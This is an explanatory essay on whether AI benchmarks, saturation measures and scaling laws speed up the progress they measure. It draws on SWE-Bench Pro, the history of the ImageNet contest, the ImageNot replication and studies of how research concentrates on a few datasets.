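# Do benchmarks and scaling-law estimates accelerate the capabilities they measure?

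## What would it mean for a measurement to speed up what it measures?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies report benchmark scores when they release a model, and investors and governments read them as signs of how fast AI is progressing. Developers also work to raise the scores, so some people argue that benchmarks make the abilities they measure arrive sooner. Critics make a similar argument about scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more computing power, and about charts that extend past progress into the future.

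SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks from the history of real software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the online forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, one reader thought benchmarks of this general kind were valuable to anyone building an AI system, because they show where it can improve. Another replied that progress is "not bottlenecked on benchmarks" and that one more would hardly change the pace. The 57-point gain is consistent with both views, so it doesn't show whether the benchmark caused any of the rise.

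The figure itself is also questionable. OpenAI audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% are broken, because some tests reject correct programs and others accept incomplete ones. If both percentages are right, the models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the whole set.

### Benchmarks, saturation and scaling laws

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) names four parts of a standard benchmark: a problem, a dataset in two portions, a measure of error, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. A model learns from one portion, the training set, and then names the digits in the other, the test set. Because a model can memorise its training images, only unfamiliar ones show whether it has learned to read digits. Some benchmark makers keep the test questions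 from developers altogether, as a held-out set. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, observes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statistical theory called for keeping them locked away.

Current methods classify about 99.87% of MNIST digits correctly, which leaves almost no room for a better method to stand out. MNIST is saturated, meaning that the top systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) bases its saturation index on R, the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of difference that chance would produce. The index is e^(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out.

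Suppose a test has 400 questions and the top five models score between 88% and 92%. By the default method, the standard error is about 9.5 points. R, the four-point spread divided by that error, is 0.42, and the saturation index is 0.84, which counts as high. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 were rated high or above. To stop very large tests from dominating the comparison, the default method treats 400 questions as if there were only 20, the square root. If all 400 are counted, the same scores give an index of 0.03, and the test no longer looks saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues changed this setting, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation stayed almost the same, but more than four-fifths of them moved to a different class. The estimate that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this setting.

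Language models are also scored by their pretraining loss, which involves no exam questions. In pretraining, the first large stage of training, a model reads a vast amount of text and predicts each next word. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the true next word a probability p, the loss on that word is −ln p, and the developer averages this over the whole text. A model that always gives the true word a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08, and raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the loss to 1.39. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts this loss from the model's size, training data and computing power. Developers can use it to estimate how good a model will be before paying to train it.

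### Direction, speed and value

People who credit benchmarks with "driving progress" may be making any of three claims. The first is steering, that benchmarks change which problems or methods researchers work on. The second is acceleration, that a given capability arrives earlier than it would have without the measurement or its publication. The third is net value, that the world is better off as a result. Writers often offer evidence for one of these claims as though it settled another.

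An invented example shows how they can differ. Ten teams work on two problems, A and B, with five teams on each. Every team makes one advance a year, and each problem takes forty advances to solve. When one problem is solved, all ten teams work on the other. Someone then publishes a test for A.

| What happens | Advances a year on A | Advances a year on B | A solved after | B solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
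| Nobody publishes a test | 5 | 5 | 8 years | 8 years |
| Three teams move from B to A | 8 | 2 | 5 years | 8 years |
| Three teams move, and the test speeds up work on A by half | 12 | 2 | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months |
| Three teams move, but half the gains on A raise only the score | 4 | 2 | 10 years | 12 years |

If three teams simply move to A, the test changes only the order of the advances. A is solved three years early, but the ten teams together still make ten advances a year and finish both problems on the old date. If the test also makes work on A faster, total progress rises and both problems are solved sooner. If half the gains on A are tricks that work only on the test, both are solved late. A leaderboard would show the same eight gains a year on A whether all of them were real or only half. Jessica Hullman had this worry about machine learning as a whole, in comments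 that Andrew Gelman reprinted in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). She agreed that shared tests had helped, but found it hard to tell how much of the apparent success was overfitting, meaning improvement that holds only on the standard benchmarks.

The table does not show whether the changes it describes are good overall. If A is the design of medicines, an early solution is welcome. If A is breaking into computers and B is defending them, then even the history in which three teams move and total progress stays the same could do harm, because the attack now arrives three years before the defence. Someone can also consistently believe that measurement speeds up progress and still favour it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to start the evaluation team ARC Evals, accepts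 that publishing what models can do may speed up AI but argues that it still reduces the danger.

### Four routes from measurement to speed

A test could make the teams on A work faster, or bring in an eleventh team, by giving everybody the same target and a quick way to compare methods. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) makes the boldest case for this, crediting the pace of recent AI to researchers sharing data, sharing code and competing on scored public challenges. Where all three practices are in place, a team can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes, change something and post a better number, and the rival responds. Donoho says progress seems notably slower where one of the three is missing. Entrants to the Netflix Challenge, for example, had common data and a score but did not widely share their code. Clinical researchers often cannot share patient data, and exploratory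 data analysis has no score to beat.

Better support would come from a field that sped up after it adopted a shared test while a similar field without one did not. Donoho's fields differ in too many other ways, including money and computing power, and he describes enormous growth in computing power over the same period. If abilities with no public test improved just as fast, that would count against the target route. Several leading AI companies also keep their methods private, so on Donoho's theory a public target should help them less than it helped the researchers who shared everything.

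A benchmark can be a useful target even if it is inaccurate. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo distinguishes a benchmark that shows developers which changes are improvements (a compass) from one that assures outsiders that a system is fit for use (a certificate). The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro make it much less reliable as a certificate, but they make it a worse compass only if they change which model or training method scores higher.

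A benchmark can also supply tasks to train on. If answers can be checked automatically, a developer can have a model attempt similar tasks repeatedly and reward the attempts that pass, which is called reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens training on the published questions themselves to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark.

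A benchmark supplies real teaching material only if models that train on tasks like its own also improve on new, unpublished tasks, not just on the published questions and near copies. Leaked questions cannot explain rising scores on a test whose questions are hidden, so comparing public and private benchmarks could help. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between the two groups, but only four of their sixty benchmarks were private, too few to show much. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a more informative case. Epoch AI tests models on puzzles from a game it has not disclosed, and models have improved at them even though developers are unlikely to have trained on that game. At least some ability therefore grows without anyone supplying matching tasks.

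Scaling laws can speed up progress by helping developers divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training text. A developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more, and a formula that finds the better split yields a lower loss for the same compute. If developers changed their recipes soon after such a formula came out, and their new models beat older ones trained with the same compute, that would be strong evidence of acceleration. The evidence would be weaker if the leading companies had already fitted the same curves in private, or if the better split saved little compute. Christiano thought that progress in language models had come mainly from scale and efficiency, and had depended little on researchers knowing in detail what the models could and could not do. If so, measurements speed up progress more by improving how developers use compute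 than by giving them targets. But he was writing in 2023, before developers relied heavily on checkable tasks, and a detailed list of a model's failures is probably more useful to them now.

Measurement can also attract money and talent. Hardt notes that company heads recite benchmark scores to shareholders. A rising curve, such as the chart by the testing organisation METR of the length of task that models can complete, might lead an investor to pay for more chips or a student to change fields. Christiano expected most of the acceleration from capability information to come this way. Investors who spent more than they had planned and could point to a published result as the reason would be evidence for this effect. Spending that was already rising at the same rate, or that ran into shortages, would be evidence against it. Christiano thought the effect was modest because the keenest developers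 were already straining the supply of chips and trained scientists, and knew their own models too well to learn much from public reports.

### The world without the test

Each of these routes involves a comparison with what would have happened without the benchmark, estimate or publication. If a capability arrives at time t₁ with the test and would have arrived at t₀ without it, the acceleration is t₀ − t₁, but we can observe only t₁. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of open questions in the field, treats it as the main hurdle to checking any method for finding causes. With a job-training programme, researchers can get round it by admitting some applicants at random and comparing the two groups. One could in principle also choose at random which AI problems get a public test, but researchers would move towards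 those problems, as they do in the table, so the neglected problems would no longer show what happens when nobody publishes any tests.

Acceleration in this sense is different from a steepening trend. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index to detect whether capabilities have begun to grow faster. The trend can steepen because companies bought more chips, even if benchmarks contributed nothing. A benchmark may also have brought every advance forward by a year while the trend still looks straight.

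Sometimes it is easier to guess when a discovery would have happened anyway. Chain of thought is the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. According to Christiano, people discovered it independently several times within two months of the release of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. Whoever published it first could therefore have brought the discovery forward by two months at most, however much later work cites them. Christiano also thinks that some of the time gained is lost later. He guesses that each day gained now by improving language-model agents, systems in which a model carries out a task in many steps, slows later progress by half a day because the easy improvements have already been made, though he is sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. A claim that something accelerated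 a capability therefore needs to specify a date.

In-house tests make t₀ hardest to know. OpenAI tracks its models on internal as well as external benchmarks, and a participant in the forum thread suggested that if the big companies all have such tests, a new public one informs society without giving the companies much. In the example of the ten teams, suppose those working on A already had an equally good private test. That test would already have sped them up, so publishing a new one would add nothing to their speed.

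The reasoning is sound, but outsiders cannot check the premise. They do not know how good the private tests are, when the companies built them, or whether staff modelled them on public ones, in which case public benchmarks did help. They also cannot see whether a company's private coding scores were already climbing before SWE-Bench Pro appeared. That comparison would do the most to settle the argument about its 57 points. Many universities and small companies, by contrast, cannot afford to build good tests of their own, so a public benchmark may speed up their work a great deal. This brings a new capability forward only if they would have been among the first to reach it, or if those who are first learn from them.

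## Did ImageNet cause the deep learning boom or record it?

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer scientists published in 2009. From 2010 to 2017 an annual object-recognition contest used its images. In 2012 a deep neural network, a model that passes an image through many layers of adjustable units and learns from examples, won by a wide margin. Within two years almost every team entered one. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives the usual account, that the 2012 result set off the deep learning revolution. Whether it did depends on how neural networks would have fared without the contest.

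### Shared tests before ImageNet

Researchers had been comparing methods on common data since the early 1960s, when Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. They put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and Highleyman offered to mail a copy to anyone who paid for the copying and postage. According to Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024), a rival team had reported that its method read 78.4% of handwritten characters correctly, but the method read 19.6% when the Bell Labs pair tested it on their own characters.

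US funders took much longer to adopt the idea. From the 1960s onwards, DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave a few AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) is a history of the field based on 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers. It describes rival schools that could not agree on whether a good theory should imitate the brain, imitate human reasoning or follow formal logic, so no result from one school could persuade another. Many of the officials funding the work lacked the expertise to judge it. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied on the speakers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

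In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed awarding it through a contest. Each team would build a program to transcribe new recordings, and the team whose program got the most words right would win the grant. Every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first round in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics from recorded speech to find the most likely words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, and when five more teams joined the next year, the statistical model won easily.

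Koch and Peterson see this as changing how the field judged progress. In most sciences, researchers argue for years over whether a result is novel, elegant, useful or true before reaching a consensus. The contest replaced that argument with one number, accuracy on unseen data, which anyone could check the same day. Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because its researchers gave up the freedom to set their own goals, but they also think this made the field too narrow.

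The researchers' behaviour supports part of this account. One complained that it was like "being in first grade again", but Orr and Kang report that laboratories were soon testing their systems every hour, and that some joined the evaluations without DARPA money. Those unfunded teams must have had another reason to take part, such as the quick feedback.

It is harder to say whether the contests made speech recognition improve sooner. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but until the 1980s computers were too slow and digital recordings too few to make them practical. DARPA may simply have held its contest when that changed. The two rounds did steer the field from rules towards statistics. Koch and Peterson say that a slump in AI funding led DARPA to try contests in the first place. If they are right, Quanta Magazine has the order wrong when it says that the 1987 result helped to bring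 on the 25-year slump.

### The contest and its winners

The makers of ImageNet took nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid online workers to check the results. By August 2014 they had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. For the contest they chose 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for the final test. The leading contest before it, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010.

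Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who organised the contest, describe its rules in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Teams trained their models on the labelled images, ran them on the test images and sent the predictions to a server. The organisers published the test answers for 2010 but kept them hidden in every later year. A model could name five objects for each photograph, because a picture of a dog in the street may also show a mailbox. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the official label. As Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, a model could name two breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign for the dog photograph and still be marked wrong. But the entrants finished in the same order when the organisers counted only the first guess or penalised some mistakes more than others.

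The organisers' lists of entrants and the count of deep learning entries in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) show that the field changed abruptly.

| Year | Teams | Lowest top-5 error using only contest images | Teams using deep neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | None |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | None |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | One |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | The vast majority |
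| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Almost all |

The only deep network in the 2012 contest was AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. It won with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The team had also trained that version on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest. With the contest images alone, its error rate was 16.4%, so its lead on equal data was 9.8 points instead of 10.9.

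Two details in the entry lists suggest that the contest did not drive progress from the start. The number of teams fell from eleven to four after the first year and had recovered only to six by 2012. The older methods had also stopped improving. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, Xerox, whose own error rate rose from 25.8% to 27.1% that year. The organisers changed some of the categories between years, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but there is no sign that a large dataset and an agreed score were enough to keep the older methods improving.

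After AlexNet, the number of teams entering rose from six to 24. That overstates the growth in interest, because some of the extra teams came for a new task, finding every object in a picture. At least four teams beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate in 2013. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports that the winning error fell to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% of a trained human, and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest.

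### Data, a common score and a public win

The most direct way ImageNet could have helped neural networks was by giving them enough data to learn from. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. A label for one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so ImageNet's 1.2 million training labels carried about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each parameter. Even this was too little to stop the network from memorising its training images, so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added shifted and mirrored copies of every picture. Without the copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper). Most earlier sets of labelled images had only tens of thousands of pictures, so it is hard to see how anyone could have trained AlexNet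 on them.

The contest also made the result hard to dismiss. In a new prologue to the reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers believed that people had to design such systems by hand. The contest server only counted errors, so it could not reject an entry for its method as a reviewer could. Anyone who doubted the Toronto team's result could also compare it with those of five other teams that had used the same images.

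LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later said that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks, AlexNet's type, until the 2012 contest. All three had championed neural networks for decades and had reason to remember the field as hostile, but the entry lists support their account. Koch and Peterson also find that the rate of publication on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while research on competing methods stayed flat.

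The Toronto team then released the code that ran its network on graphics processors, which made it easy for others to follow. The next year, a team from Adobe and the University of Illinois built on the AlexNet paper and scored 15.2%. ImageNet now had the shared data, shared code and public score that Donoho credits for fast progress.

Measurement accounts for only some of ImageNet's effect. The 1.2 million labelled pictures would have been just as useful for training without a contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* insists that progress comes from a shared competition, not from a large dataset by itself, and it treats the falling error rates as a fair proxy for the field's progress. But the error rates would have fallen in the same way if the data and faster chips had caused all the progress and the contest had merely recorded it. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of scientific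 contests, more cautiously says that the contest did not provoke the new methods but was a "catalyst and solid test bed" for them. The speed at which rival teams switched to deep learning is better evidence of the contest's influence than the error rates are, because better chips alone would not explain why so many teams switched in the same year.

### Faster chips and earlier victories

The rival explanation is that neural networks were about to succeed anyway. According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet was almost identical in design to a network that LeCun had built in 1989. But AlexNet was far larger, with 6,000 times as many parameters as the roughly 10,000 in LeCun's network. Besides the data, the larger network was made possible by the graphics processor (GPU), a chip designed for video games that does many simple calculations at once. Andrew Ng and his students showed in 2007 that GPUs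 could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. The Toronto team took five to six days to train AlexNet on two ordinary gaming cards, and wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the GPUs' memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate. They expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve their results.

Neural networks were also succeeding elsewhere. On MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits, the best error rate was already below 0.3%. In 2011 a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won a contest to recognise German traffic signs. That year, researchers at Microsoft used deep networks to cut errors in transcribing telephone conversations by about a third. If vision researchers had not seen the ImageNet result in 2012, they would soon have had other results like it to consider.

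These successes make ImageNet look less special, but they do not show that shared tests were unnecessary. MNIST is a benchmark, the traffic-sign result came from a contest, and speech researchers had used common tests since Wayne's first round in 1987. A sudden turn to neural networks in a field without shared tests would be much stronger evidence that the chips were enough to cause the boom.

GPUs alone don't explain the timing either. Five years passed between Ng's demonstration and AlexNet, and of the 21 teams that entered the first three ImageNet contests, only one used a deep network. Other teams knew about GPUs. The University of Amsterdam, for example, used one to train its 2011 entry, but with an older method. GPUs were improving throughout this period, so a network of AlexNet's size may not have been practical to train in 2007. By 2012, though, any university department could get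 the equipment, and almost nobody in the contest was using it to train deep networks. The most natural reading is that GPUs and data made AlexNet possible, and that the contest led other researchers to accept it sooner.

### ImageNot

Moritz Hardt, whose essay on test sets came up earlier, gives benchmarks more credit than this. Writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and says the field has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards. He admits that he is judging in hindsight. He reasons that if progress is real and researchers made it by competing on benchmarks, then benchmarks must in some sense have worked. That does not follow if the same researchers would have found another way to compare their methods.

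Hardt argues that benchmarks worked despite their faults because they rank methods reliably. A model's score may fall sharply on new images, but a model that beats another on one dataset usually beats it on the next. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this by collecting new test images the same way the originals were collected. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. However, the models had all trained on ImageNet, and the new test used ImageNet's categories.

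Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went much further in *ImageNot*, asking how different a dataset could be from ImageNet and still have supported the same advances. They built one that matched ImageNet in size but in little else. They took nouns from the captions in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures from the web, and discarded those that belonged to an ImageNet category or had too few pictures. They then used RoBERTa, a text-only language model, to measure how closely each caption matched the dictionary definition of its noun, and kept the 1,000 nouns with the best matches and 1,000 pictures for each.

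No person checked ImageNot's labels, and many of its pictures do not match them. ImageNet's makers had verified their pictures by hand and reached 99.7% precision in a sample of categories. ImageNot's categories also differ from ImageNet's, which include 147 kinds of dog. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained a network to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from, it was right 97% of the time.

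They then trained nine milestone designs from the decade after 2012 on ImageNot from scratch. Because they knew what ranking to expect, they might have kept adjusting a disappointing model until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they started with the settings that each model's inventors had used on ImageNet, gave every model the same number of trial runs, and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train at all.

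The nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. From best to worst, they were EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer, ResNet, Inception, DenseNet, MobileNet, VGG and AlexNet. Scores were much lower on ImageNot, but the relative gains were almost the same. On ImageNet, accuracy rises from 57% for AlexNet to 85% for EfficientNet V2, a ratio of 1.49. On ImageNot, it rises from about 40% to about 60%, a ratio of 1.5. Salaudeen and Hardt plotted each model's improvement over AlexNet on one dataset against its improvement on the other. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.01, and the correlation was 0.99.

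So ImageNet's careful labels and choice of categories mattered little for telling better designs from worse ones. This weakens the argument that ImageNet succeeded because its makers had designed it unusually well. Bad labels need not spoil a ranking, because they lower every model's score together. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a later proof by Hardt's group that a benchmark maker with unreliable annotators does best to collect just one label per picture. A cheaper and messier contest could probably have picked out AlexNet too. If so, the field depended less on this particular group deciding to build ImageNet.

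The labels did matter for training. Salaudeen and Hardt also trained networks on each dataset and then adapted them to CIFAR-10, a small set of tiny pictures in ten categories. When they retrained only the last layer, the networks that had started on ImageNet did notably better. ImageNot was about as good as ImageNet for measuring models but worse for training them, which is a reason to consider ImageNet's contribution as a benchmark separately from its contribution as training data.

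Other experiments limit how far the ranking result generalizes. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, trained 500 convolutional networks on ImageNet and eight other datasets. A design's performance depended strongly on the dataset, and on some datasets the designs that did better on ImageNet tended to do worse. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tuggener and colleagues sampled their 500 designs from one broad family, while Salaudeen and Hardt chose nine famous designs that differ greatly in quality. Almost any reasonable test would put EfficientNet above AlexNet. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn that chance could reorder models with nearly equal scores.

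The number of categories may explain more of the conflict. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to fewer categories, its rankings of designs agreed much better with those on the other datasets. ImageNot matches ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures in each. It therefore shows that different pictures would have favoured the same designs, but leaves open whether a much smaller contest, such as PASCAL VOC with its 20 categories, would have done so.

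Both ImageNet and ImageNot also consist of pictures from the web. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tested models on images that people had collected for practical purposes. For designs newer than VGG (2014), an extra point of accuracy on ImageNet mostly came with a gain of less than a twentieth of a point on these images. The main exceptions were wildlife camera photographs, where the gain was about a tenth of a point, and microscope images of proteins, where it was more than a quarter. Many of the later gains that appear on both ImageNet and ImageNot may therefore have done little for the tasks people wanted vision systems to do.

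ImageNot has a more basic limitation as evidence of what would have happened without ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt could retrain only existing designs, and all nine became famous partly because they did well on ImageNet. A design that its inventors abandoned after it failed on ImageNet in 2013 might have come first on ImageNot. The experiment shows that researchers with ImageNot would have recognised AlexNet and its successors as improvements, but not whether they would have come up with the same ideas or found better ones.

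ImageNot's main limitation is that it replaces one contest with another, so it cannot show when neural networks would have taken over without any contest. The Toronto team would still have had its GPUs and, if somebody had published the 2009 dataset, its photographs. It would not have had the earlier winners' scores to beat, and conference reviewers could have rejected its paper as they had rejected LeCun's. But the speech results were already out and chips were getting cheaper every year, so the doubters could hardly have held out for long. The contest seems more likely to have brought the boom in computer vision forward by a year or two than by ten, though this estimate rests on the order of events, not on measurement.

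## Do benchmarks decide what researchers work on?

The ImageNet contest helped turn almost a whole field towards neural networks within two years. One contest can't show how common such shifts are, or how much choice researchers keep once a benchmark is popular. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, looked for a wider pattern by tracking which datasets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020.

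### A few datasets from a few places

Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a public website where researchers listed the datasets their papers used and the scores their models got. The site's software also searched for more papers. They sorted the papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis (telling whether a text is positive or negative), and dropped the smaller half of the tasks because the study's measures are unreliable in small samples. That left 133 tasks and 26,691 papers, which had used 2,063 datasets a total of 49,008 times.

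They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If papers on a task use n datasets, and xᵢ is the number of times they use dataset i, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄),

where x̄ is the average number of uses. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and approaches 1 as they converge on a single one. Suppose that researchers on some task use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. The corrected coefficient is 0.60, which was also the median for the real tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, a rise of that size would take the favourite from about 62 uses in a hundred to 70.

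The coefficient can rise without anybody switching to the most popular dataset. If researchers in the example publish four new datasets and other people use each of them once, the coefficient rises to 0.77, even though the old four are as popular as before. Koch and colleagues report that the trend largely holds under other measures. Still, researchers kept making new datasets that few others used, which probably contributed to the trend.

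Researchers often preferred datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task, but datasets made for other tasks accounted for 57.8% of use. That median share was 71.9% in computer vision but only 27.4% in language processing. In image generation, only about 7% of papers tested models on a dataset made for generating images.

Bernard Koch, who co-wrote the history of AI benchmarking with Peterson, said in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), that researchers use widely recognised datasets partly because a paper needs one to look legitimate, even when they know of a dataset that suits the problem better. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the same pressure as the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new method must beat the best existing score on some benchmark to be worth publishing.

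Twelve institutions, most of them Western, introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses. According to the interview, the data covered about 400 institutions, and the leading ones owed their position mostly to one or two datasets each. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading face recognition datasets. Koch and colleagues suspect that such institutions shape the research agenda through these datasets, but say their study does not test this.

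Research would concentrate on a few datasets if benchmarks steered researchers, but cost could also explain the concentration. A good dataset can cost millions of dollars, so most groups use somebody else's. This borrowing even counts against the strongest version of the steering claim, that benchmarks determine which problems researchers choose. People who wanted to generate images started without waiting for a benchmark and then tested their models on well-known image datasets, so they seem to have chosen the problem first. Those datasets could still have influenced which methods they kept, because they judged every idea by its results on them.

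### A different selection, a different winner

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a method's apparent success depends on the choice of test. Many benchmarks combine several tasks and rank models by their average score. The researchers, from Google and DeepMind, recalculated the averages with some tasks left out.

One of their examples is the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle very long inputs. The models tested are variants of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The Transformer needs much more computation as its input grows. The tasks are classifying long texts, matching documents, working out nested operations on lists of digits (ListOps), classifying images fed in pixel by pixel, and judging whether a path joins two points.

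| Tasks counted | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | BigBird | Transformer | Longformer |
| All except paths | Transformer | BigBird | Longformer |
| All except ListOps | Sparse Transformer | Performer | BigBird |
| ListOps only | Reformer | Synthesizer | Transformer |
| Paths only | Performer | Linformer | Linear Transformer |

BigBird wins overall, but it wins no single task and reaches the top three only on document matching. Without the path task, the ordinary Transformer would have come first, and a reader might have concluded that the redesigns were not worth the trouble. The Sparse Transformer would have won if ListOps had been left out. The ranking changes this easily partly because the scores are close. But researchers who see only the ranking will tend to build on the winner, even if its lead is narrow.

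The same thing happened on SuperGLUE, a popular benchmark of eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 55 models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, and six different models came first on at least one combination.

By contrast, nine famous vision models kept exactly the same order on ImageNot, a substitute for ImageNet. But ImageNot changed the pictures and kept the task of sorting them into 1,000 categories, while Dehghani and colleagues changed the tasks and compared models that were closer rivals. Both results could hold if large improvements show up reliably on benchmarks but luck partly determines which good method ranks first. Some of the SuperGLUE results fit this explanation. Three of the weaker designs did not reach the top five in any of the eleven selections of tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list.

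A method that no popular test favours is worse off than BigBird's rivals, because few people will try to improve it. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, shows how this could happen. According to Dehghani and colleagues, seven of its eight tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text, for example to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Transformers are well suited to this because they can relate every word in one text directly to every word in the other. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE. They suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged people to develop convolutional networks for language.

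That is a guess, and the evidence doesn't settle it. Two of the three designs that never reached SuperGLUE's top five were convolutional, which suggests that they were just worse. But most SuperGLUE tasks also require a model to relate two texts, so changing the mix of those tasks would not help a method that is good at other things. Convolutional networks had also received less attention. Researchers working on GLUE had collected "standard GLUE tricks", and a new design that could not use them started at a disadvantage.

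### What companies chose to show in 2025

All of this evidence comes from a period when researchers published most of their methods and had to satisfy reviewers, who could ask why a paper had no results on a well-known dataset. A company that announces a model on its own website does not have to satisfy reviewers.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 appeared with only one model. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of questions from an American mathematics contest for school pupils, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in about a quarter.

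Although Baack and colleagues call this landscape fragmented, it is quite similar to the pattern Koch and colleagues found. In both cases a few benchmarks are very popular and a large number get almost no use, which would produce a high Gini coefficient. But here companies choose the benchmarks, and they do so for an announcement after they have trained the model, so a high score may reflect what they were aiming for or merely what turned out well.

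Developers also create benchmarks themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to present its own model, and more than half of these dated from 2025. OpenAI featured ten of its own. It is hard to say that such a benchmark steered the company's research, since the company presumably built it to measure something it already cared about.

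Companies, like academics, seem to favour well-known benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in the 2025 announcements came after that report. Developers apparently wanted a score that customers and journalists would recognise, despite doubts about the exam's answers.

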